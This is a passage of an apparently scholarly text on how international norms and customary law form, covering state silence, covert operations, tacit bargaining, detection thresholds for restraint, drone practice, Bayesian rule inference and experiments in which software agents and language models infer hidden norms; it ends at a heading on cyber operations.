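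The judges in the Nicaragua case drew on a silence by the United States that meets the Commission's conditions unusually well. The United States had voted for a General Assembly declaration against intervention, but said at the time that it was "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The assembly later repeated the essentials in another declaration, which called them basic principles of international law, and this time the American representative made no such reservation. The United States plainly knew of the text, and had already shown that it would object when it did not want to be bound.

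Few silences are this easy to interpret. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) studied the role of silence in the law on when states may use force. They defined silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response to a stated legal position, or to conduct that reflects one, and examined how scholars had used such silences in legal arguments. They also catalogued the letters in which states told the Security Council that they were using force in self-defence, and counted more than 400 between October 1945 and the end of 2018.

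Scholars had relied on silence after a wide range of operations, including Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe in Uganda, Colombia's 2008 attack on a guerrilla camp in Ecuador and the campaign against Islamic State in Syria that began in 2014. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), a summary by Lewis and colleagues of their own research, lists many of these operations. They concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal force. They also found that scholars who treated silence as significant did so more often than not to support wider claims to use force. This is unsurprising, because the state using force is usually the one making a claim, and counting silence as agreement tends to favour that state.

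Other UN members apparently don't routinely learn of the letters to the Security Council, so some governments may have stayed silent because they didn't know there was anything to answer. Their silence would fail the Commission's test even though the claim was on record at the UN. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend that states receive these letters more directly and systematically. In their view, only certain forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, and there is arguably a strong presumption against treating silence alone as acceptance of a claim to use force.

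They found this pattern in legal scholarship, so it doesn't show that governments or courts interpret silence the same way. But they point out that government lawyers regularly rely on scholars' work, so a doubtful inference could enter official legal advice that way.

The international lawyer Danae Azaria appears to start from the opposite position in *State Silence as Acceptance*, treating acquiescence as a "presumption of acceptance". But she also describes it as exceptional and strictly qualified, so the two accounts may differ little in practice. Under both, an observer must first establish what the silent government knew and why it should have objected. This is especially hard with cyber operations, because a victim may not notice the damage for years.

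### Secret acts and open secrets

A secret act cannot help to build custom until other states know of it, but legal bodies disagree about how public it has to be. Aronsson-Storrier compares three of their texts. For the International Law Commission, other states must know of the practice, but the public need not. The International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, requires practice to be public. It adds that a secret act which comes to light probably doesn't count unless the state tries to justify it legally. In a Red Cross study of the customary law of war, practice counts if a state has communicated it to just one other state or a relevant organisation, and even a confidential message to the Red Cross is enough. Aronsson-Storrier finds this last position striking, because other states still couldn't react.

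Lawyers also give different reasons for excluding covert acts. Some think states share an understanding that concealed acts don't count. Others infer from the concealment that the state believed it was breaking the law, or assume that nobody else knew. Aronsson-Storrier doubts the last two in particular. A state can hide a lawful operation for diplomatic reasons, and the press may report a covert operation widely while hardly anyone notices an open one.

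Aronsson-Storrier would therefore require both that the act is publicly known and that the state has acknowledged it, instead of requiring publicity alone. Acknowledgement matters because other states then know that they will be taken to acquiesce unless they react. A legal justification makes the state's claim clearer, but an act without one could still count as practice. The East African strike doesn't count under this test, however many newspapers covered it, because no government has acknowledged it.

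Partial acknowledgement is harder to deal with. Aronsson-Storrier's main example is the American drone campaign in Pakistan under President Obama. A government may defend a kind of strike in general terms without admitting to any particular one, and other governments then can't tell whether they need to object. A 2012 Harvard speech by Stephen Preston, then the CIA's general counsel, left a similar gap. Preston explained well how American law governed the agency's activities but said little about international law, according to Anderson (2015) in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*.

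Anderson's post introduces an article of the same title by Perina, whose premise is that covert conduct is sometimes lawful. A state that hides lawful conduct loses the chance to reinforce or develop the law and leaves this to others. Perina suggests that a covert breach may damage the rule less than an open one, because an act the state doesn't acknowledge has no value as a precedent. But Perina also considers unacknowledged conduct inherently corrosive, since it makes people doubt that the rules bind anyone, and rules that nobody believes in can fall into disuse.

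These two effects work against each other, and which one is stronger probably depends on how often the conduct occurs and how many people know of it. One well-hidden strike does little harm to the ban on force. A hundred strikes that everyone knows about and no government explains would still create no formal precedent, but they would make it hard to believe that the ban restrains anybody. Secrecy also makes breaches harder to detect, which gives each state less reason to hold back.

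When states won't discuss a well-known operation, other people do. Secrecy still surrounds the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Iran in 2010, yet both became focal points of legal debate. Aronsson-Storrier thinks such debate can help clarify a vague term like "force". It could do less for a claimed right to strike first against a threat that is not imminent, because states have taken a more active part in that argument. Such debate also risks giving a few experts a great deal of influence, including some who may advise powerful governments. The book's example is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. An observer who finds a rule in such a text still has to check whether states have accepted it.

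Hidden practice can also create norms among the people who know about it, even if they all work for one agency. Intelligence officers who see colleagues run the same kind of operation for years without a reprimand are likely to regard it as normal, whatever their government says in public. Deeks (2016) describes a view that intelligence matters so much to states that it should face few legal limits. Deeks contrasts this with a formalist view that the law binds intelligence officials exactly as it binds soldiers and diplomats, regardless of "history and practice to the contrary". The formalists may well be right about the law, but the contrary practice is still evidence of the norms insiders follow.

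The same could happen in a military unit that uses AI to find targets. Suppose its analysts get used to approving the targets the software proposes after a one-minute check, although the published policy calls for a careful review. The short check is then the unit's rule in practice, but it contributes nothing to customary law while other states don't know about it. If the details leak and the government disciplines the analysts, it confirms the published policy. If the government instead announces that the law requires only a one-minute check, it makes a claim that other states can accept or reject.

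## How rules form without an agreement

The analysts in that unit never agreed to spend only a minute on each target. Rules can also form between enemies without an agreement, even when they cannot talk to each other.

### Limits that both sides can see

In *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), also a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two rivals can limit their conflict without an agreement. He called the process tacit bargaining. Both rivals want some limit, though they may prefer different ones, and each has to guess where the other will stop. They can settle on the same limit if one stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. Schelling called such a point a focal point.

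Schelling tried the idea on an informal sample. In one puzzle, two partners each claimed a share of $100 without communicating, and got what they claimed only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two commanders who wanted to avoid a clash each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Most players on each side chose the river, and the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines. The map had only one river, while it had several roads that might have served as well had there been just one.

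Adding information can make a focal point harder to find. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax, and most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When the puzzle also gave family sizes, spending habits and other details, most people chose an equal split. None of the extra details stood out, even though they might have supported a fairer division.

Schelling's best-known military example is poison gas, which the European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. "No gas" was a simple limit. Other possible limits, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defense, would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. In the Korean War, the line between atomic weapons and all others was similarly clear, and a limit on the size or targets of atomic bombs would have been much harder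 to hold.

Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree leaves no obvious place to stop. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can stand firm there, but one who retreats to 49% will seem likely to keep going. Each side also has a reason to respect a limit it dislikes, because if it breaks that limit, the two sides may not find another in time to stop a war from spreading.

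Schelling's puzzles are weak evidence about how generals would behave, since the players had little at stake and probably thought alike. Schelling didn't claim to know how often tacit bargains succeed, and he found the actual restraint over gas and in Korea more persuasive than the theory. The theory is more useful for predicting what kind of limit rivals could keep to. "A person must approve every strike" is a better candidate than "appropriate human control", but a person can approve a strike after ten minutes' thought or after ten seconds, so the rule still leaves a question of degree.

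One side can sometimes create a focal point by itself. Schelling imagines two people in a plane, one of whom remarks that if they ever had to find each other on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. If they later parachute out separately, the other will go there too, even if he hates climbing. A government or company that announces a simple limit on its use of AI might influence its rivals in the same way, even if they never endorse it.

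### How likely does detection have to be?

A conspicuous limit gives rivals a place to stop, but they also need a reason to observe it. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints a passage in which Schelling describes the understanding about gas as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". The European powers had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but Schelling thought it only gave them a bargain they could keep if they chose.

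Game theorists study this kind of restraint by repeating the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. In each round, a side receives *R* if both hold back and *P* if both cheat. A side that cheats while the other holds back receives *T*, where *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low if leaders are impatient or expect the rivalry to end soon. The chance in each round that the other side detects cheating is *q*. Suppose that detection ends cooperation for good and that there are no false alarms.

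A side that cheats gains *T* − *R* immediately. If its rival detects this, it loses *R* − *P* in every later round, because both sides now cheat. All those later rounds together are worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times as much as one round today. Restraint therefore holds if the immediate gain is no larger than that future loss multiplied by the chance of detection:

*T* − *R* ≤ *q* × (*R* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

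Solving for *q* gives the lowest chance of detection that will sustain restraint:

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *δ*) / (*δ*(*R* − *P*))

Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1. Cheating then gains 2 now, but a cheater who is detected loses 2 in every later round. At *δ* = 0.9, all the later rounds together count as much as nine current ones, so a detected cheater loses 18, and a one in nine (0.11) chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At *δ* = 0.6, the later rounds count as much as only one and a half current ones, so a detected cheater loses 3, and the chance of detection must be at least 0.67. If *δ* is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. The thresholds are the same for a side that plans to cheat in every round until its rival notices, because it faces the same choice each time.

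An army can hardly hide a gas attack from its victims, so the chance of detection, *q*, is close to 1 and even fairly impatient rivals may hold back. But a software update that removes a human approval step from a drone may change nothing a rival can see. With a *q* of only 2% per round, rivals in this example would need a discount factor of at least 0.98 to hold back. The required chance of detection also rises with the gain from cheating, and would double if that gain were 4 instead of 2.

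False alarms make this worse, and they are likely with software, since a remotely piloted drone can look as if it were choosing its own targets. Suppose that a false alarm ends cooperation in 5% of the rounds in which both sides hold back. At *δ* = 0.9, the chance of an alarm when someone actually cheats must then rise from 0.11 to 0.21, because the cooperation that restraint protects will probably end sooner. Real governments might forgive a first alarm, which would reduce the harm from false alarms but also weaken the deterrent to cheating.

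Reciprocity is therefore more likely to support limits on things that rivals can observe, such as where a weapon is deployed or whether it exists, than limits on how its software works. Inspections could help by raising *q*. Outside observers usually find software as hard to check as rivals do, so a lack of reported breaches of a software limit may only mean that nobody could see one.

### The precedent a breach sets

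Retaliation is harder to organise among many states than between two. One country's economic sanctions, for example, may just divert trade to other countries. In *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, Verdier and Voeten (2014) propose a motive for compliance other than fear of retaliation. A state may obey a customary rule because breaking it would set a precedent that could weaken a rule the state wants to keep.

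On this theory, even retaliation can be risky, since other states may take it as a sign that the rule is gone. In 1903 a Belgian court let a company sue the Netherlands, although states then generally gave one another immunity from lawsuits. The Dutch could have let their own courts hear cases against Belgium, but they kept giving every state full immunity for several decades. In *A Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela* (2015), Verdier and Voeten suggest that the Netherlands may have feared that an exception for Belgium would look like abandoning the rule. Governments whose diplomats are attacked also expel the other state's diplomats or cut diplomatic ties rather than attack its diplomats in return.

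Verdier and Voeten tested the theory in *How Does Customary International Law Change?*, which records whether and when 121 states stopped giving foreign governments immunity for commercial activities. They found no evidence that other states singled out those that switched for punishment. States generally applied one policy to all foreign governments and switched only once. States that exported more were less likely to switch, but became more likely to as their export markets switched. This fits the theory well, because a big exporter has more to gain from preserving the old rule, but much less once its export markets have dropped it.

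Immunity is a favorable case, however, because courts decide it in public. Verdier and Voeten accept that precedent has little effect when states can easily hide their breaches, unless a breach is discovered. They add that reciprocity, retaliation and reputation share this weakness. So if breaches of a limit on software are too hard to detect for reciprocity to protect the limit, a concern for precedent can't do much to protect it either.

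In *Precedent and Custom* (2015), the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin points out another gap by asking why a state would care about precedent if it might not survive the war it is fighting, or if it never expects to need the rule again. A tyrant may care only about keeping power this year. Verdier and Voeten agree that their theory initially predicts a breach in such cases, and they expect custom to form less often where such cases are common. In the repeated game, these governments have a very low *δ*. A rule that holds in peacetime may therefore fail in a desperate war, which is when a limit on weapons matters most.

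The theory also helps explain how governments justify breaches. A government that wants an exception for itself but values the rule has reason to define the exception narrowly, as Verdier and Voeten say governments did when they debated intervening in Syria in 2013. A government that wants to end the rule should say clearly that the law has changed, to set the strongest possible precedent.

### From advocates to everyday practice

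A leading account in political science begins with persuasion rather than with rivals' calculations. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a typical life cycle for international norms. Advocates, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough do, others follow in a "cascade", partly for the sake of their reputation. Eventually people may take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

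Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach 20 states, around 1930, and then spread to about 48 more in the next 20 years. Support for a ban on landmines reached 60 states in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

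The one-third figure is a tentative generalisation, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point when they do. Some states also matter more than others. Britain and France were especially important in the landmine campaign because they produced the weapons, yet the treaty spread without the United States. The treaty's supporters also had a definite text to cite.

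Bode and Hendrik Huelss, another political scientist, argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that accounts of this kind give too much weight to public debate. They argue that norms can also emerge from how people develop and use a technology. These norms are often procedural, meaning they concern the proper way to carry out a task. For example, engineers decide how long an operator has to reject a target, instructors teach operators when to trust the display, and military units get used to working that way. The people who run the system may therefore decide how much control a person should have before diplomats discuss it.

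In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss discuss submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, which states regulated only after using them in war. But debate can also come before use, as when states banned blinding lasers before these became fully operational.

### Drone strikes and the two orders

*Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) distinguishes a legal order from a normative order to describe how such practices relate to law. The international legal order consists of institutionalised standards such as treaties, declarations, resolutions and established custom. The normative order is wider and includes accepted interpretations of those standards, as well as shared ideas of appropriate conduct that may be unstated and unconnected to law.

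States can change the normative order by arguing for a new interpretation of self-defense, or just by designing and using weapons in a certain way. Governments know fairly reliably what to expect from one another when the normative order matches the legal order. Bode argues that the law restrains states less if the two diverge, because states have more interpretations available to justify using force.

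Bode's example is targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a selected person who is not in its custody. Before September 2001 most governments, including that of the United States, publicly condemned it. Since then the United States, Israel, Britain, Turkey and several others have acknowledged, openly or by implication, that they kill terrorist suspects or members of armed groups this way. Armed drones made this easier. The technology had existed for some time, but after the 2001 attacks it came to seem the appropriate tool against terrorists abroad, because it was expected to allow precise strikes at no risk to a country's own troops.

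Bode does not conclude that the law has changed. Only a few states regularly carry out targeted killings, and many others have said nothing, a silence that could mean several things. The controversy over the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 also suggests that the rule against assassinating another state's leaders is largely intact. Bode thinks that the United States and Israel would be very unlikely to accept targeted killing as a general practice. Verdier and Voeten's theory would predict this, since both countries have their own officials to protect.

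The change is therefore limited to some governments, which now treat killing terrorist suspects as more appropriate than they once did. It is also a weak example of a norm forming silently, because the United States and Israel publicly defended their strikes as self-defense, and Bode classes this practice as largely deliberative. A better test of the theory is the design of weapons, where Bode argues that a reduced role for human operators has come to seem normal.

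### Is a common practice an accepted one?

One objection is that this theory confuses what is common with what people accept. Bode and Huelss describe the normative order partly as "the regularity of practices", but regularity alone can't distinguish a norm from a habit. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness", and that researchers should look for evidence of a norm separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because if frequent drone strikes were the norm, the norm could not explain why the strikes are frequent.

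*Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, 2025) also separates norms from practices, because each can change without the other. The Hague Convention of 1907 and the UN Charter suggest that states at war ought to declare it. Governments have largely stopped declaring war since the Second World War, but the formal rules haven't changed. The lapse alone doesn't show whether governments think they are doing anything wrong.

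Bode partly anticipates the objection. In her view, not every practice creates a norm, and a norm still requires a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which can concern efficiency instead of morality. This is reasonable up to a point. A crew can regard a quick check as the proper way to do the job without thinking it morally good, and Bicchieri would call this a normative expectation. But a commander can think that drones work best without believing that anyone ought to use them, and so have no such expectation.

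The evidence needed to tell a norm from a habit is often missing. Finnemore and Sikkink say that when people have fully absorbed a norm, conforming to it may provoke no reaction. So a routine that nobody comments on could be a deeply rooted norm or just a habit. As with speeding, the reaction to someone who departs from the routine helps to show which it is. If superiors reprimanded an analyst for taking ten minutes over each target, for example, the one-minute check would be a norm in that unit. Outsiders rarely hear about such cases, so many claims that a practice has become a norm remain unproven, even though norms can clearly form this way.

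A routine that nobody has accepted can also shape a later rule. Schelling observed that precedent influences negotiations far more than its logical or legal force would justify, because it gives the parties an obvious place to settle. If governments negotiate a limit on autonomous weapons, they could settle on the amount of control that people have over existing weapons. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode found that participants in UN talks on these weapons had ignored existing practice, distanced themselves from it or spoken of it approvingly, but had not scrutinised it.

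## Telling a rule from self-interest or inability

Suppose that no army has ever let an armed drone fire on people without an operator's approval. The armies may accept a rule against it, they may have nothing to gain because operators still choose targets better than the software does, or they may be unable to do it because their software can't tell a soldier from a farmer. An observer who knows only that they have held back can't tell which explanation is right. Better software would remove the inability and perhaps the lack of interest, and the restraint would then probably end unless the armies also accepted a rule.

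Governments often accept rules that suit them, so a rule and self-interest can both explain what they do. Here, "self-interest" means self-interest alone, where nobody would see anything wrong with acting differently if that became advantageous.

### Is custom only self-interest?

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner think states' interests explain most of what lawyers call customary international law. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law on capturing ships and cargo in war). They concluded that most of the supposed rules reflected "pure coincidence of interest", and attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of states. They doubted that states generally shared many patterns of conduct.

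Two navies at war might leave each other's fishing boats alone without any sense of legal duty. Their interests might coincide, so that neither captures the boats because they aren't worth a warship's time, and each would spare them whatever the other did. Under coercion, the weaker navy spares them because the stronger one has threatened it. Goldsmith and Posner compare such threats to a monopolist's price war, in which a large firm accepts losses to get rid of smaller rivals. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both navies would like to capture boats but hold back for fear of retaliation.

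Andrew Guzman, another law professor, also assumed that states are rational and self-interested but reached a different conclusion. In *The Promise of International Law* (2006), he argued that such states have reason to comply with the law because they have reason to value a reputation for complying. A state whose navy seized a few fishing boats might find other governments less willing to trust it over something more important. The law would then affect the state's conduct by changing what was in its interest. Similarly, Lorite Escorihuela's *Translation of Common Sense* points out that custom can constrain states in the short term while reflecting their long-term interests, and traces this idea in legal argument back to the Lotus case.

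Goldsmith and Posner replied that their critics mostly complained about method instead of addressing their empirical claims, and that the critics had more in common with them than the critics admitted, according to the abstract that the law blog Opinio Juris posted in *Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner Respond* (2006). They still rejected the idealistic view that their book had criticised when they described it as "today in shambles" in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (Posner and Goldsmith, 2021).

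They are right that Guzman shares much of their approach, since the states in his account also comply because they benefit from it. But this gives their case only limited support. A government can lose its reputation for compliance only if other governments expect it to comply, and a rule that people follow because of such expectations is a norm by Bicchieri's definition. Their thesis would also be empty if every motive a government could have, including concern for its reputation under the rule, counted as an interest that competes with the rule.

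Coincidence of interest is the more serious challenge because it involves no expectations. Verdier and Voeten's study is some evidence against it in the area of immunity, since exporting states became more likely to change their policy as their export markets changed theirs. Coercion is harder to classify. There is probably a rule if the stronger navy spares fishing boats too and other states think it is entitled to punish those that don't, but only a threat if it captures boats whenever it likes.

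An observer therefore only needs to find out whether a state's conduct depends on what other states do and expect, not whether states ever act against their interests.

### How to examine the record

The candidate rule has to be specific enough that someone could break it. "Armies keep drones under human control" is too vague, because almost any evidence would fit it. A better candidate is "An army doesn't let a drone fire on a person unless an operator has approved that target." The observer should also specify whose rule it is and what exceptions it has, such as for drones that defend a base. The observer should write all this down before looking at any cases. Otherwise, they may add an exception for each breach they find, until the "rule" only describes what armies did.

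The next task is to list the occasions when breaking the rule was possible and advantageous. An army without suitable drones reveals nothing about a rule on using them, just as a driver doing 40 in a traffic jam reveals nothing about the speed limit. A useful occasion would be one when a drone had working software for firing on its own, jamming cut its link to the operator, and it let a valuable target escape. Without such occasions, even decades of restraint are no evidence of a rule. The most useful occasions come just after a change, such as new software that makes independent firing feasible and attractive. If armies continue to hold back then, their restraint is hard to explain by inability or self-interest.

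For each occasion, the observer should record conduct, justification and reaction separately. Suppose a drone fires by itself, the defence ministry blames a software fault, a rival government expels diplomats and two allies say nothing. The firing counts somewhat against the existence of a rule forbidding this, the excuse and the expulsions count for it, and the allies' silence is ambiguous. An observer who recorded only that the incident "caused outrage" would lose most of this evidence.

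Cases that count against the rule are easy to miss, because the known cases are a biased sample. Journalists and scholars write about a breach that causes a scandal, but may never hear of one that other governments ignored. Anyone who starts from famous incidents will therefore find that breaches nearly always provoke a reaction. It is better to choose the sample before knowing the outcomes, for example by taking every state that owns such drones. Verdier and Voeten's study of immunity also included states that hadn't changed their policy.

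Finally, the observer should consider what evidence would have stayed hidden from the public. Secret breaches make a rule look stronger than it is, while private protests make it look weaker, because a government that complained only through its ambassador looks as if it didn't care. Restraint can be hidden too. If a commander forbids drones to fire without approval and the crews obey, the public may never learn of the order.

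### A worked example with invented numbers

An observer can combine such evidence using Bayes' theorem. They first give each explanation a probability, called a prior. They then multiply each prior by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that only one explanation can be true.

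| | Rule | Self-interest | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| *Likelihood of restraint when a breach looked profitable* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the restraint | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| *Likelihood that an army denies or excuses its exposed breach* | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the denial or excuse | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| *Likelihood that others punish the breach* | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
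| Probability after the punishment | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

For the restraint, the products are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for a rule, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for self-interest and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for inability. They add up to 0.51, so the probability of a rule is 0.14/0.51, or about 0.27. This is only a little above the initial 0.2, because restraint is even more likely under inability than under a rule.

More restraint of the same kind would make a rule less probable. If the armies held back on ten such occasions, and the observer multiplied by the same likelihoods each time, the probability of a rule would drop to 0.05 and inability would account for nearly all the rest. An unbroken record of restraint can therefore be poor evidence of a rule until the observer has shown that the armies were able to break the rule.

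One army's drone then fires by itself, and the army denies it or makes an excuse. This raises the probability of a rule to 0.50, and when other governments punish the army, it rises to 0.86. The calculation uses only what followed the breach. A fuller version would also count the breach, which shows that at least one army was able to let a drone fire by itself, but also that it was willing to.

Together, the three pieces of evidence favour a rule over self-interest by 56 to 1, but over inability by only about 12 to 1. The prior still matters, because a sceptic who initially gave a rule a probability of 0.05, and kept the other two explanations in the same proportion to each other, would raise that probability to only 0.56 after seeing the evidence.

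The result of 0.86 is the probability of a shared rule, not of a law, because none of these items shows that governments considered independent firing illegal.

### Linked evidence and hidden cases

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. For example, if there is no rule, an army's excuse must not make punishment any more or less likely. This is doubtful, because a rival might treat an excuse as a confession and take the opportunity to impose sanctions. If an excuse raised the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.3 under both self-interest and inability, the final probability of a rule would be 0.67 instead of 0.86. If punishment automatically followed every excuse, the probability would stay at 0.50.

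Selective disclosure can do as much damage. Suppose that every punished breach becomes public, but only one in ten unpunished breaches does. If there is a rule, the public learns of 60 punished breaches and 4 of the 40 unpunished ones out of every 100, so about 94% of the known breaches were punished. Without a rule, it learns of 10 punished breaches and 9 of the 90 unpunished ones, so about 53% were punished. A known breach is therefore less than twice as likely to have been punished if there is a rule, rather than six times as likely, as it had seemed. The final probability of a rule falls to 0.64.

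Hidden breaches also weaken the evidence from restraint, because apparent restraint may be an unnoticed breach. If nine in ten breaches stay secret, the probability of seeing none on a given occasion is 0.97 under a rule, 0.92 under self-interest and 0.99 under inability. These values are so close that seeing no breach leaves the probability of a rule at 0.20. If a government chooses which cases to reveal, the observer also has to estimate how it chose, and may do little better than guess.

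### Programs that learn norms by watching

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an "agent" (a program that acts in a simulated world) enters a society in that world and has to work out its norms.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), a fuller version of a 2015 abstract, used a network of 35 points that agents travelled between. A norm might forbid a point or require agents to go from one point directly to another. For each candidate norm, the observer compared the hypothesis that it existed with the hypothesis that there were no norms at all:

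odds after an observation = odds before × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

The observer updated these odds using the routes agents chose and the punishments they received. Suppose an agent has four equally good routes, and three of them would break a candidate norm. If agents comply with norms 99% of the time, taking the fourth route multiplies the odds of that norm by about four. If the fourth route is the only one available, taking it leaves the odds unchanged. This is the mathematical reason for listing the occasions when a breach was possible.

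An unpunished breach is strong evidence against a rule only if other actors were likely to notice it. In the experiments, others noticed 99% of breaches and punished 99% of those they noticed, while 1% of moves drew punishment for unrelated reasons. An unpunished breach therefore divided the odds that a norm existed by about 50. If others had noticed only 5% of breaches, the same formula would have reduced the odds by just 5%.

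When agents broke the norms 1% of the time, about 65% of the plans the observer chose after 20 observations complied with the real norms, and its choices covered 96% of the compliant plans. When agents broke them 30% of the time, these figures were 67% and 85%. Two older methods, one relying on punishments and the other on mostly compliant behaviour, did much worse. They inferred too many norms and ruled out nearly everything that was allowed. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, since the test norms were written in its notation.

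Cranefield and colleagues assumed that the observer knew each agent's goal and every route open to it, and treated all the routes as equally attractive. An observer of armies rarely knows either the goals or the options. Because the routes were equally attractive, self-interest couldn't explain why an agent avoided one, so the experiment left out one of the main rival explanations. The observer also had to consider a fixed list of possible norms. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, relaxed this requirement by generating candidate norms from a grammar, and tested the method on a simulated robot arm.

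### Mistaking circumstances for rules

Self-interest plays a larger role in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024). The agents gathered apples beside a river that had to be kept clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty on cleaners to clean the river when it got too dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. It assumed that the others were pursuing their own rewards within shared norms, so it could infer a norm when an agent passed up a reward it would otherwise have pursued.

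After 300 steps, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. Watching for longer helped it find more real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

The newcomer inferred some false norms because circumstances never gave agents a chance to break them. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because nobody had ever done so. But the cleaners had never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". An observer of states would make the same mistake by concluding that a weapon was forbidden when no war had yet given anyone a reason to use it.

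Inability also caused the opposite error. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners but often failed because they had to chase the cleaners to do so. Even at the end, the newcomer gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4. Similarly, a government that keeps missing a reporting deadline because it has too few staff may still accept the deadline as binding. Its apologies would help to show this, but the experiment included neither apologies nor punishments.

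In another experiment, three agents started without any established norms. Each assumed that the others shared some norms and tried out the ones it thought likely. This search helped create a set of norms that the agents eventually agreed on, though many were useless. Something similar could happen among governments if each mistook the others' habits for obligations and began to comply.

### Language models as newcomers

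More recent experiments use language models, which are trained on a lot of text about human norms, so researchers invent arbitrary norms that can't already be in the training data. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small model in a group that discussed difficult exam questions. The other members shared their answers only if the small model followed an unstated norm, such as using a particular symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response."

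The newcomer largely failed when it had only a memory of earlier discussions. It did better when a second model, often a stronger one, edited its messages to fit the norm. But the edited messages also included the personal habits of individual members, which nobody enforced. The models mostly kept copying these habits even when messages were limited to 200 words and one habit, opening with a sonnet, used up much of that space. With the strongest editing model, both accuracy and compliance with the real norm then fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

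Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested larger models in simulated places such as cafés and shops. Each model had 200 steps to learn one of 50 hidden norms, and saw a red cross whenever anyone broke it. It then had to complete new tasks without a single violation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding 55.3% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty lay in working out the norm. Across half of the norms, the best human performance on each averaged 88.0%.

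The models learned mainly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed norm 173 times without penalty, but dropped the idea only when its own move was punished. Human participants reported learning mostly from watching others or from a mixture of watching and their own experience. Analysts who study states can learn only from others' breaches and punishments, so this weakness would matter if they used such models to search diplomatic records for rules.

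The two studies' results on habits differ somewhat. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol already had a perfect score, then gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. But choosing norms that the model already solved perfectly made this test easier than the one by Wynn and colleagues.

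Real states are much harder to study than any of these societies. In *NormGym* the norm never changed, every punishment was public and immediate, and the other agents followed scripts. A government may punish a breach years later, give a false reason, or hold back for a while only because it knows others are watching.

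## What states said and did about cyber operations

Governments have broken into one another's computer networks for decades, and since the late 1990s they have discussed rules for doing so at the United Nations. A cyber operation uses computer code to achieve something in or through a network, such as copying a ministry's emails or cutting off a city's electricity. The record of these operations is incomplete because victims may not notice them for months and governments rarely admit to them. But it is much longer than the record for AI and includes declared rules, breaches, excuses and punishments.

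### The declared rules

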